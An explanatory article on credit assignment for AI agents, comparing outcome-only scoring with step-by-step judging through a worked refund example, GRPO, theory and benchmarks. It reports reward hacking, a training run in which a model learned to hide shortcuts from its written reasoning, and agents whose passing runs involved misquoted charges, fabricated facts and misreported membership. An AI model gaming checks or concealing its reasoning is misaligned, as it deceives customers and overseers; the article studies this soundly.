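# Judging learned behaviour by its final score: what end-of-episode results hide about the decisions behind them

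## How one final score stands in for many decisions

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action in a sequence contributed to a later result. It arises whenever many decisions are judged by one result, as when a chess player loses a game after forty moves. An AI agent (a program that works on a task by repeatedly acting and observing what happened) may take dozens of steps to repair a piece of software, and the result is whether the software then passes its tests. Developers use that single result to compare agents and to train them through reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent so that behaviour that led to good results becomes more frequent.

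Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, named the credit-assignment problem. A program playing chess or checkers either wins or loses, but each game involves a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit among them. If a task takes a million decisions, giving each a millionth of the credit is sensible only when the decisions are nearly independent, and machines that did this were, in Minsky's judgement, weak problem solvers. A program by Friedberg tried to learn programming by reinforcing individual instructions whenever the whole program containing them worked, and it took about a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. Sutton's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), took up the part of the problem that concerns time. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive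 Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes the learning rule Sutton was developing for the thesis. It trains a second component, a critic, to predict future reward, so that the learner gets feedback as soon as the prediction rises or falls instead of waiting for the end. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had done something similar, though, as Barto recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019), nobody fully appreciated the connection at first.

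The sequences have since become very long. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for large language models and reports that an agent's run can last from 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one call to the model plus whatever the outside world returns. In one set-up for SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Some common training methods spread the final result evenly over the whole run. If the run fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang calls this a crude approximation but says it works when runs are short.

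### Runs, scores and chances

An episode, or run, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the last. Its trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions and what it observed after each one. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses "episode" and "trajectory" interchangeably, but it helps to distinguish the attempt from its record because people who judge runs often keep only the result and discard the record.

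That result is the final score, which is given once at the end of the run and may be a pass or fail, a number of points, or a win. In general, an agent may receive a reward after every action. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end, often with later rewards counting for less. When every reward except the last is zero, and the last counts in full, the return is the final score.

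Some results exist only by comparison, as when a person picks the better of two agents' answers to the same request, or two programs play each other at Go. A system's win rate is the share of these contests it wins, so a system that wins 55 of 100 has a win rate of 55%. Calculating that rate reduces 100 runs to 100 verdicts, and then the verdicts to one number.

To estimate an agent's success probability at a step, we can stop the run there, copy the situation exactly, and let the same agent continue from it a hundred times. The share of continuations that succeed is the estimate. Reinforcement learning researchers use a more general quantity, the value of a state, which is the expected return from that state if the agent keeps acting as it usually does. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, this value equals the success probability. For example, if 20 of the 100 continuations succeed,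 the expected score is 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0, or 0.20.

Barto explains that a prediction of this sort assumes that the learner's rule for responding to situations stays fixed, and averages over all the ways the future might go. So a success probability applies to a particular agent in a particular situation, and a more capable agent might have much better prospects in the same situation.

A final score can differ greatly from the result that earlier positions made likely. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a player who reaches an unfamiliar board position. The game then moves to a second position, which the player knows from long experience leads to a loss 90% of the time, but this time the player wins. A learner that pairs each position with the final result will rate the unfamiliar position as winning, because the only game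 that has passed through it was won. Sutton argues that the position is probably bad, because it led to a bad position and the win was luck. This assumes that the 90% figure applies to this game. Sutton concedes that the final result would be the better guide if players who arrived from the first position always won from the second.

### A refund that went wrong

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a customer wants to return a pair of headphones. The agent opens an outdated copy of the shop's refund policy, looks up the order, computes the refund under the old rules, and issues it. An automatic check then compares the payment with what the current policy allows and records a fail because the amount is wrong.

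Suppose also that somebody knew the agent's probability of success at every step. At the start it is 0.60, meaning the agent gets 60 in 100 such requests right. Once the agent has opened the outdated policy, the probability drops to 0.20, because it only occasionally notices the date at the top and goes back for the current version. The agent then looks up the order correctly, which is routine, and the probability stays at 0.20. After computing an amount, the agent seldom returns to question the rules behind it, so the probability falls to 0.05. Once it issues the refund, the money is gone and the probability is 0. These numbers are invented, and in practice they take work to obtain. But anyone who had them could divide the fall from 0.60 to 0 among the four steps, since, as Sutton showed, the gap between a prediction and the final result is the sum of the changes in between.

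The shop has only the word "fail". Someone who starts from that word can build a decent case against any of the four steps:

- Opening the outdated policy was the mistake, and everything afterwards followed from it.
- The order record showed the date of purchase, which ought to have alerted the agent that the old rules no longer applied, so the lookup was the missed chance.
- Computing the refund was the mistake, because that is where a wrong amount first appeared.
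- Issuing the refund was the mistake, because until then no money had moved and the agent could still have asked a person to check. (This step is also easy to blame simply because it sits next to the result.)

The final score is consistent with all of these. Comparing the actual run with four other possible runs on the same request, each of which goes wrong at only one step, shows why. In the last, the agent reads the right policy and works out the right amount, but pays the wrong customer.

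| Run | Start | After opening a policy | After looking up the order | After computing the refund | After issuing it | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chance lost on the policy | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Whole chance lost on the lookup | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Whole chance lost on the computation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| Whole chance lost on the payment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Fail |
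| The actual run | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | Fail |

The shop can't find out which decisions went wrong just by collecting more failures. Forty failures in a hundred requests could be forty runs like the one in the first row, or ten like each of the first four. A team that blames the computation will rewrite it and leave the outdated policy where the agent can find it again.

### Three questions for one number

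People use a final score to answer several different questions, and it suits some much better than others.

Final scores work well for deciding which of two systems is better. If the refund agent passes the shop's check on 600 of 1,000 requests and a rival passes on 700 of 1,000 requests of the same kind, the shop has good reason to switch, even without knowing why either agent fails. Luck in single runs mostly evens out over a thousand runs. The shop must still trust that its check measures what it cares about.

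The final score doesn't show whether an agent conducted a particular run properly. Suppose the old refund policy and the current one happen to allow the same refund on headphones. An agent that opens the old policy by mistake still pays the right amount and passes. On another day it follows every rule and fails because the payment service is down. More generally, Pignatelli and colleagues note that when feedback is late, noisy and carries little information about causes, it is hard to tell lucky outcomes from those produced by informed decisions. In the refund case, though, an auditor who reads the trajectory will spot the outdated policy without knowing how the run ended.

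The same auditor may get stuck on the remaining question, which is what decision changed the result. That is a question about what would have happened otherwise, and a log contains only what did happen. Zhang gives a small proof of how bad this can get, which translates easily into refunds. An agent can pay by card or by bank transfer. Half the customers are of one hidden type and half of another, the log doesn't record which, and by some quirk the agent always pays the first type by card and the second by transfer. Every run passes. Now consider two ways the world might be:

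- Card payments work for everybody, while transfers work only for the second type. Choosing card over transfer then raises the chance of success by one half, on average over all customers.
- Transfers work for everybody, while card payments work only for the first type. Choosing card then lowers the chance of success by one half.

The logs from these two worlds are identical, so no method can determine from the logs alone whether paying by card helps or hurts, or by how much. To find out, an investigator needs either extra assumptions about how the agent chose, or a way to return the agent to exactly the same situation and try both options.

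Even then, the investigator has to say what the alternative was. Opening the outdated policy looks worse than opening the current one, but perhaps no worse than opening no policy and guessing. Zhang therefore treats different replacement actions, and different rules for how the run continues afterwards, as defining different quantities. This may be why researchers agree more readily on the informal question than on how to measure the answer. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen paraphrases of Minsky's question from later papers and find that they converge, but still decline to give a definitive account of what credit should be.

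### Three views

People who build and test agents respond to this in three main ways. Some would score only the outcome, since that is what the agent is for and a plain result is hard to dispute. Others would give each action its own rating (a step score), arguing that a mistake should count even if the run succeeds. A third group would change one decision, have the agent rerun the episode from that point, and see whether the result changes.

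They disagree on four questions, and most of the disagreement is about evidence. The first is how much final scores and win rates leave undecided, even when there are plenty of them. The second is whether step scores add information to the outcome or largely repeat it. The third is why blame tends to shift towards the last action. The fourth is whether replay can find the decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. This is hard because a failed run can succeed on replay without any correction. When the refund agent is restarted from just after it opened the outdated policy, with nothing corrected, it still passes one time in five.

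## The case for scoring only the outcome

People who would score only the outcome argue that even if some decisions matter far more than others, nobody has to know which ones. If a shop can check whether the right refund reached the right customer, it can run its agent thousands of times and train it to repeat what it did in the successful runs. Over that many runs, helpful decisions should appear more often in successes than in failures, so the training will tend to favour them.

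### Reasons to leave the steps alone

Outcomes are usually easier to check than steps. A simple program can check whether a refund matches the current policy. But people can disagree about whether the agent should have looked up the order before reading the policy, and someone has to make that kind of judgment for every step of every run. Zhang examined the full text of 42 papers proposing credit-assignment methods and found that 32 of the methods include some way of coping when nobody can reliably check an intermediate step.

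Step scores can also penalise a good method because it is unfamiliar. Suppose the refund agent discovers that the shop's payment system displays the refundable amount for each order, so it stops opening the policy. A grader with a checklist would mark the agent down for skipping the policy, while a grader who looks only at the payment would not. If the displayed amounts are sometimes wrong, the resulting errors will soon lower the final scores.

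Anyone who scores individual steps has to decide what makes a step good, which scoring only the outcome avoids. Rereading the policy, for example, might be sensible caution or a waste of time, and the answer may depend on how careful the agent is.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known application of this view. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it for getting the final answer right. They gave an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the result between the correct markers, but nothing rewarded the content of the reasoning. The researchers suspected that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model tried. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also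 began to write longer solutions, and to stop, write "wait", and go back over its earlier work. Nobody had taught it to do that, and a grader that favoured tidy solutions might have trained the habit away.

DeepSeek's researchers gave three reasons for not using process reward models, which are trained to score each step. Heavy training against a learned grader tends to produce reward hacking, where the model finds ways to raise its score without doing the task any better. Retraining the grader also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole training process.

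But they raised the same three objections to learned graders of final answers. When training the full R1 model, they used a learned model of preferences for general requests such as writing, which have no answer key. They used it only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 training steps, because they found longer use could lead to reward hacking. So their experience mainly supports using answer keys and automatic tests rather than learned judges of any kind. It favours scoring outcomes over individual steps only because an answer key can check outcomes. The objection about reward hacking would apply no more to a program that verifies every line of a mathematical proof, although such a program scores steps.

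### One reward for every token

DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows how one final reward can shape thousands of small decisions. The model first produces a group of answers to the same question (16 in DeepSeek's case), and each answer gets a reward r. The advantage of an answer is then

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage produces a stronger push. Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. One limits how much a single batch can alter the probability of an answer, and the other pulls the model back towards a recent version of itself.

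GRPO compares answers within a group because questions differ in difficulty. Without that comparison, the model would get credit just because a question was easy. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used method, takes its baseline from a critic like Sutton's. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which avoids training a second network.

Suppose the refund agent handles the same request four times, each in a separate copy of the shop's system. Two runs pass and two fail. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each fail has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

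| Run | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Opened the current policy, computed the right amount, paid the customer | 1 | +1 |
| B | Opened the outdated policy, then made an arithmetic slip that happened to give the right amount | 1 | +1 |
| C | Opened the outdated policy, applied it correctly, paid the wrong amount | 0 | −1 |
| D | Opened the current policy, computed the right amount, paid the wrong customer | 0 | −1 |

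In run B, opening the outdated policy gets +1, and so does the arithmetic slip. In run D, two good steps get −1 because of what the agent did afterwards. Minsky thought sharing credit equally like this was sensible only when decisions are nearly independent. Across the four runs, opening the outdated policy gets +1 once and −1 once, and so does opening the current policy, so on balance the group gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

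### What averaging repairs and what it costs

Now suppose a large group of runs in which the agent opens the outdated policy one time in five. It then succeeds 20% of the time, as before. After opening the current policy it succeeds 70% of the time, which makes 60% overall. The standard deviation is about 0.49, so a pass gets an advantage of about +0.8 and a fail about −1.2. The advantage averages about −0.8 for runs that opened the outdated policy and about +0.2 for runs that opened the current one. Training will therefore make the agent open the outdated policy less often, although nobody looked at that step. Lucky runs like B still get undeserved credit, but failures outnumber them four to one among the runs that opened the outdated policy.

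That −0.8 is the fall in success probability from 0.60 to 0.20, divided by the standard deviation. So for a step that occurs often enough, averaging final scores recovers the quantity the shop lacked when it had only one failed run. The best argument for scoring outcomes alone is probably that credit can be badly wrong in nearly every run and still be right on average.

Measuring a decision's effect from outcomes alone can take many runs. Suppose that choosing one option over another at some step changes the success rate by d, and that success rates are near 50%. The difference between two success rates, each from n runs, has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). Reducing that error to half the size of d takes about 2/d² runs with each option. The choice of refund policy changes the success rate by 0.5, so eight runs with each option are enough. But in a run with a hundred decisions, a typical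 decision might change the success rate by only 0.01, which would require 20,000 runs with each option.

Long runs also make each update noisier. The update from one run adds up a contribution from every step, and each is weighted by the same advantage, whether or not that step affected the result. If the contributions are of similar size and roughly independent, the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. A run of 100 steps then produces an update with ten times the variance of a run of ten steps, and much of that variance comes from steps that made no difference to the result.

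Scoring only the outcome was practical for DeepSeek because a program could mark answers with little computation. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. An agent that repairs software or deals with customers, however, needs a working copy of its environment for every attempt. Hard tasks waste many of these attempts, because the agent learns from differences in reward within a group, and there are none when every run gets the same reward. If an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 will contain no success.

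More runs also won't fix a bad check. If the shop's program compares amounts but ignores names, run D passes every time. Averaging then reinforces the agent's carelessness about names along with everything else it did, and a bigger batch reinforces it more reliably.

### Spreading the outcome more finely

Much recent research tries to use fewer runs by crediting steps with different shares of the outcome. Zhang counts 56 such methods from January 2024 to July 2026. Of these, 21 deal with written reasoning, 31 wholly or partly with agents, and 4 with groups of agents working together. The main approaches derive a step's share from quite different sources.

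| Approach | How a step gets its share | What the approach needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | Run the agent several times from that step and average the results | A way back to the same situation, and computing power for the extra runs |
| Repeated situations | Compare runs that reached the same situation and then acted differently | Situations that recur |
| Shapley values | Average what the step adds to many different combinations of the other steps | Results, or good estimates, for those combinations |
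| Learned step scores | Have a trained model rate the step | Training data, and a grader that stays reliable under pressure |
| Hindsight | After the run, estimate how the result would have changed under another action | A sound estimate of something that never happened |
| Information gain | Credit a search for how much it improves the agent's grasp of the answer | A way to measure that improvement |

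When such a method works, it can correct for a lucky run without waiting for other runs to offset it. In run B, continuations from just after the agent opened the outdated policy would succeed only 20% of the time, so that step would get negative credit even though the run passed.

The gains in practice are uneven. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, Su and Wen (2026) trained a mid-sized open model to search and edit files from a command line, and compared several training methods under the same configuration. GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, treats each run as a whole, while GiGPO and HGPO make finer comparisons between runs that reached the same or similar situations. GSPO beat each of the finer methods on seven of nine sets of tasks. On questions about data tables, it got 70.1% right, against 56.8% for GiGPO and 44.3% for HGPO. The finer methods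 had a clear lead only in checking clinical notes against health records. Su and Wen point out that GiGPO and HGPO need situations to recur, but an agent exploring a large file system may hardly ever see the same thing twice.

Their own method, Action Advantage Assignment, compares the structure of commands instead. Two commands that do the same thing to different files count as similar, and a run gets extra credit if it did better than other runs that issued similar commands at the same turn. The method also adjusts credit by comparing the branches that runs took after similar histories. It beat GSPO on eight of the nine sets, in one case by 26.5% to 10.9%, which is a good sign for finer credit. But the runs lasted at most six steps, so the experiments don't show how the method would do over a hundred turns, where the need for it should be greatest.

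An advocate of outcome scoring can accept a method like this with little concession, because the outcome is still the standard of success and the method only accounts for it better. It computes every share from the total reward of complete runs (which here included a small bonus for progress), and no one has to decide in advance what a good command looks like.

### A theorem about totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, defend outcome scoring on more general grounds. They compare two learners studying the same recorded runs, in which an agent earns some reward at each step. The first learner sees every step's reward, and the second sees only the total for each run. They proved that, under certain conditions, the extra data the second learner needs grows only polynomially with the length of the runs. Conventional wisdom held that the second learner's problem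 was fundamentally harder, and a standard analysis suggests that the data required could grow exponentially.

The second learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions and picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards with the fitted ones and applies any algorithm that learns from step rewards. The theorem concerns how wrong the fitted rewards can be about a new way of behaving. With probability at least 1 − δ,

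|predicted expected total − true expected total| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n).

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs in the data, and N is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage, as the largest factor by which the new behaviour makes any action in any situation more common than it was in the data.

Suppose the recorded agent chose at random between two buttons at each of 20 steps, and the new agent always presses the first. If earlier presses don't affect later situations, the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to press the first button at each step, so C is 2. But the new agent is about a million times as likely as the old one to press the first button 20 times in a row. A naive analysis requires enough data to handle that factor of a million, but Jia and colleagues showed that enough data to handle the factor of 2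 is sufficient.

This is hard to prove because errors can cancel. A fitted reward might be too high for early steps and too low for late ones, yet match every total in the data. It could then give wrong totals for new combinations of early and late steps. The proof rules this out by assuming that the future depends only on the present situation and action. If many runs pass through the same situation, different beginnings are combined with different endings. Errors in the beginnings can offset errors in the endings across all these combinations only if both errors are nearly constant, and constant errors that offset each other don't change the total.

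The theorem needs several other assumptions:

- The recorded runs are independent and come from one fixed way of behaving.
- The true reward function is among the candidates.
- A run's total is the sum of its step rewards, and each of these depends only on the current situation and action.
- The recorded runs cover whatever the new agent will do, so that C isn't too large.

Even polynomial growth can require a lot of data. To keep the bound the same as the run length H grows, the number of examples n has to grow with the cube of H, so runs ten times as long may need a thousand times as many examples. This is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave to further research whether the dependence on length can be removed.

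The coverage assumption is a bigger problem for language models. When a model writes one token at a time, its situation is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. C then becomes about as large as the million in the button example, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss training of this kind. An agent that keeps its full history in view has much the same problem, so the theorem is least helpful for the systems at the centre of current debate.

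Learning from outcomes alone has another limit when the learner has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in a broad class of such problems. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the reward function if the learner sees only outcomes, but only with the square of the dimension if it sees the reward for each step. The paper also shows that a learner that first fits a reward model and then uses it to guide exploration can get stuck in runs from which it learns nothing new.

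None of this would help the shop with its headphone refund, even if every assumption held. The theorem limits the error in expected totals, but many different sets of step rewards produce the same totals. Adding 0.3 to the first step's reward and subtracting 0.3 from the second's changes no total and no ranking of agents, but it greatly changes which step gets the blame in a particular failed run. Knowing the true step rewards wouldn't help either. The shop's reward is zero until the payment and then 1 or 0, so the true rewards would assign all the credit or blame to the payment, although the agent lost most of its chance of success when it opened the wrong policy.

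Jia and colleagues also proved that a learner can replace the step rewards with each action's advantage without changing which behaviour is best. An action's advantage here is the change it makes to the expected total if some fixed agent takes over afterwards. Using the success probability itself as the step reward can go wrong, because it rewards the agent again at every step for a chance of success it already had. For the failed refund, the advantages would be −0.40 for opening the outdated policy, 0 for looking up the order, −0.15 for computing the amount and −0.05 for issuing the payment. But people usually estimate advantages by restarting the agent from individual steps, and then they are no longer relying on the final scores of ordinary runs.

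### When a penalty reached the reasoning

Advocates of outcome scoring can also point to what happens when developers reward the process. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers who want to discourage cheating may be tempted to penalise reasoning that mentions it. This happened by accident in a training run at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for reward hacks, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, also reached the model's written reasoning.

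The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts held roughly steady, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions.

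The model could improve its score under the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, since a shortcut that gets past the check still earns the reward for a correct result. Anyone who had seen only the 61% would have thought that cheating was disappearing. Any step score that depends on what an agent writes about itself has the same weakness, but it is less of a problem for steps that a system records independently. The refund agent can't avoid a penalty for opening the outdated policy by describing the policy differently, because the file system has logged which document it opened.

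Measuring the process by reading the model's reasoning gives the model no incentive to hide anything, as long as the resulting judgments aren't used in training. Google found the problem by comparing the model's reasoning with its solutions, and could not have found it from final scores alone. Even after the accident, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a person or program reading its reasoning would have caught many of them.

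*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes similar accidents at another developer ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood worries that such accidents mislead developers about their models. Developers might miss misbehaviour or mistake it for an honest error. Later models that learn from the affected reasoning could pick up the same habit. These harms would hardly matter if the reasoning had been worthless as evidence before the accidents.

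DeepSeek scored R1's answers for helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. For harm, it assessed the reasoning as well. A developer would understandably want to catch dangerous content wherever it appears, but Google's accident suggests that a model trained this way could learn to leave a harmful plan out of its reasoning while still carrying it out.

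Scoring only the final output doesn't remove the risk either. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes models that were trained in simple artificial environments and penalised for mentioning in their output that they had cheated in a certain way to complete a task. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning, which was never penalised.

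## The case for judging every step

Run B passed the shop's check although the agent opened the wrong policy and made an arithmetic error. Outcome training still discourages such mistakes, because over many runs an agent that opens the wrong policy usually fails, but it doesn't discourage bad methods that usually succeed. Suppose the shop requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before paying a refund, and the agent stops doing so. Nearly all customers are honest, so nearly all refunds still reach the right person. The agent passes about as often as before, and the final scores don't reveal the problem until a thief claims a refund.

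An agent can also make up information and still reach the correct result. It might promise a customer that the money will arrive by Friday when nothing it has read mentions a date. The payment is right and the run passes, but the agent has misled the customer. Anyone who reads the trajectory can find the skipped identity check and the made-up date.

A defender of outcome scoring could reply, sensibly, that the shop should add the identity rule to its check. The program would then be judging a step, because it can test the rule only by looking at what the agent did before paying.

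### From marking mathematics to marking agents

Research on step scores for language models started with school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that feedback on final answers alone produced about as few wrong answers as feedback on every step, and needed less labelling. But to get correct reasoning, they needed either step feedback or a learned model that imitated it. With these, they cut the share of right answers that rested on faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then worked on harder competition problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled about 800,000 solution steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers trained a process reward model on the labels.

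*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which applies process reward models to agents that analyse data, gives their general form:

r_t = R(h_t, τ_t), and r_run = A(r_1, r_2, …, r_T).

Here r_t is the score for step t, h_t is the history before it, τ_t is the step itself (the agent's reasoning, its action and what it observed), and A is a rule for combining the step scores, typically a sum or a mean.

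To train such a model on human labels, annotators mark each step y = 1 if it is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. The model outputs a probability p that the step is right, and training adjusts the model to reduce

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

which is small when p is close to the label. People are slow and expensive, though, so researchers often label a step with the agent's success probability just after it, estimated from sampled completions (several restarts from that point). A cruder version labels the step good if any of the completions succeeds.

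These two kinds of label measure different things. In the headphone refund, a person would mark opening the outdated policy as wrong and looking up the order as right. Sampled completions would give both steps about 0.20, because the lookup doesn't change the agent's chances of success. The cruder rule does worse. It would usually give opening the outdated policy a good label, because at least one of eight completions would succeed about 83% of the time. If the agent skips the identity check, nearly every completion passes, so skipping it gets an excellent label. A model trained on labels from completions learns to predict the final score, so it misses whatever the final score misses. Catching broken rules with step scores requires labels from people or the rules themselves.

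How the step scores are combined also matters. If 59 steps of a 60-step run score 0.98 and one disastrous step scores 0.10, the mean is 0.97, barely below the mean for a run that scores 0.98 at every step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, which would separate the two runs clearly, giving 0.03 for the first and 0.30 for the second. But multiplying also lowers the scores of long runs, so even the second run scores poorly.

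Researchers also test how well step judges assess agents. Chae and colleagues built such a test in 2025 for agents that browse the web. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) follows its design, but splits runs from four existing tool-use tests into single decisions and checks whether a process reward model can tell the right action from a wrong one. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), people labelled the steps of tool-using agents, with a neutral label for exploration that neither helps nor harms. Language models acting as judges leaned towards positive labels and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. An average step score would have overrated some of the weaker agents, which had a higher proportion of correct steps because they gave up early and so had less opportunity to pile one mistake on another.

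### A gate for corrupt successes

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) makes the strictest form of the argument for judging steps. Its method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, looks for corrupt successes, which are runs that reach the required end state even though the agent broke a rule or misreported facts on the way. The method sorts the agent's actions into reading information, changing records and communicating with the customer, then compares them with the written policy and with the data the agent's tools returned. It derives four integrity checks from these comparisons.

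| Check | What the judge compares | Example of a failure in the airline tests |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the rules | Cancelling a ticket for a reason the policy doesn't accept |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent said about the rules with the rules | Telling a Gold member that one bag is free when the policy allows at least three |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did with what it did | Agreeing to transfer a customer and never doing so |
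| Data faithfulness | Facts the agent stated with the data it had received | Giving a flight's departure time as 5 p.m. when the system showed 11 p.m. |

Each check returns 1 if the whole run is clean and 0 if there is a violation anywhere in it. Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it dealt with every direct question. The gated score is the product

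gated success = success × compliance × policy faithfulness × execution × data faithfulness × wishes × questions,

so a single zero voids the success, and a good mark elsewhere can't buy it back. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a related formula for research agents, multiplying measures of efficiency and sound evidence by 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Neither formula gives any credit for good steps in a failed run.

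Cao and colleagues tried the gate on τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulated the customers. The agents were Mistral-Large-3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking, and each attempted every task four times. All three agent models date from 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current agents.

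| Agent and setting | Success rate | After the gate | Share of successes corrupt | Tasks passed in all four trials | After the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

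In the shop, Mistral beat Kimi by seven points on ordinary success but lost by eleven points after the gate was applied. The airline ranking stayed the same.

Some runs passed despite alarming errors. Mistral quoted a customer $69 to upgrade a basic-economy ticket, then charged $209 after the customer agreed. The run passed because the final booking was exactly what the benchmark required. In another run, a customer with ordinary membership insisted they were a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account and saw the correct membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague, who might well have paid Gold-level compensation as a result. GPT-5 passed because it had looked up the account and made no changes to the database.

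The agents also differed in the kinds of violations they committed. In the airline tests, 78% of Kimi's violations were cases of breaking or misdescribing the policy. Made-up data accounted for 28% of Mistral's violations but only 5% of GPT-5's. A developer could use this breakdown to decide what to fix first, whereas a success rate of 40% or 48% doesn't show what went wrong.

### How far to trust the judge

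GPT-5 judged every run by reading the policy, the whole conversation and the benchmark's reference answer, then listing violations. It therefore judged its own runs as well as those of the other models, and it had the fewest corrupt successes in both settings. A judge that overlooks the kinds of mistake it tends to make would also produce this result. The comparison between Kimi and Mistral doesn't have this problem.

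Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and agreed that 94% to 95% were corrupt. Removing the false alarms lowers the corrupt share from 27% to 25% for GPT-5, from 38% to 35% for Kimi and from 78% to 74% for Mistral, so false alarms can't account for the main finding. But nobody checked the remaining successes for violations that GPT-5 had missed, which is where any bias towards its own runs would appear.

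To confirm that an agent had done something it shouldn't, the researchers checked whether it had taken an action that wasn't in the reference answer. This check agreed with GPT-5's judgment in 155 of 171 cases. But GPT-5 had seen the same reference answer, so if that answer left out a legitimate action, both could be wrong in the same way.

The gate is also very strict. A typical conversation had about 23 turns, and one false statement in any of them was enough to void the run. Kimi got a violation for saying that basic-economy tickets can't be modified without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. That counts the same as taking $209 from someone who had agreed to $69. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. For now, the range of 27% to 78% is best read as the share of successes with at least one violation of any kind, and only some of those would really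 harm a customer. The figures for all four trials are stricter still, because one violation in any of the four conversations is enough to fail the task.

The benchmark also had faults. In one run, a customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that was non-refundable under the airline's rules. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, but the program playing the customer put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so the conversation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking. The run passed because the database hadn't changed. It would have failed if GPT-5 had made the booking, even though the policy allowed it.

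At least one other GPT-5 run ended the same way. The simulator can produce this pattern by itself, so the finding that GPT-5 tends to promise an action and not carry it out is less secure than the others. The paper also treats the agents slightly unevenly. It attributes GPT-5's missing booking to the simulator but lists a similar missing action as one of Mistral's violations, though that conversation also stopped at the customer's confirmation. Mistral had several other violations in that run, so it would have failed the gate anyway.

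### What turns up in the logs

If the score, the reference answer and the simulated customer can all be wrong, somebody has to read the record of what happened. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this argument for agent testing generally in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They use "log analysis" to mean the systematic study of what an agent received, what it did and how the test graded it.

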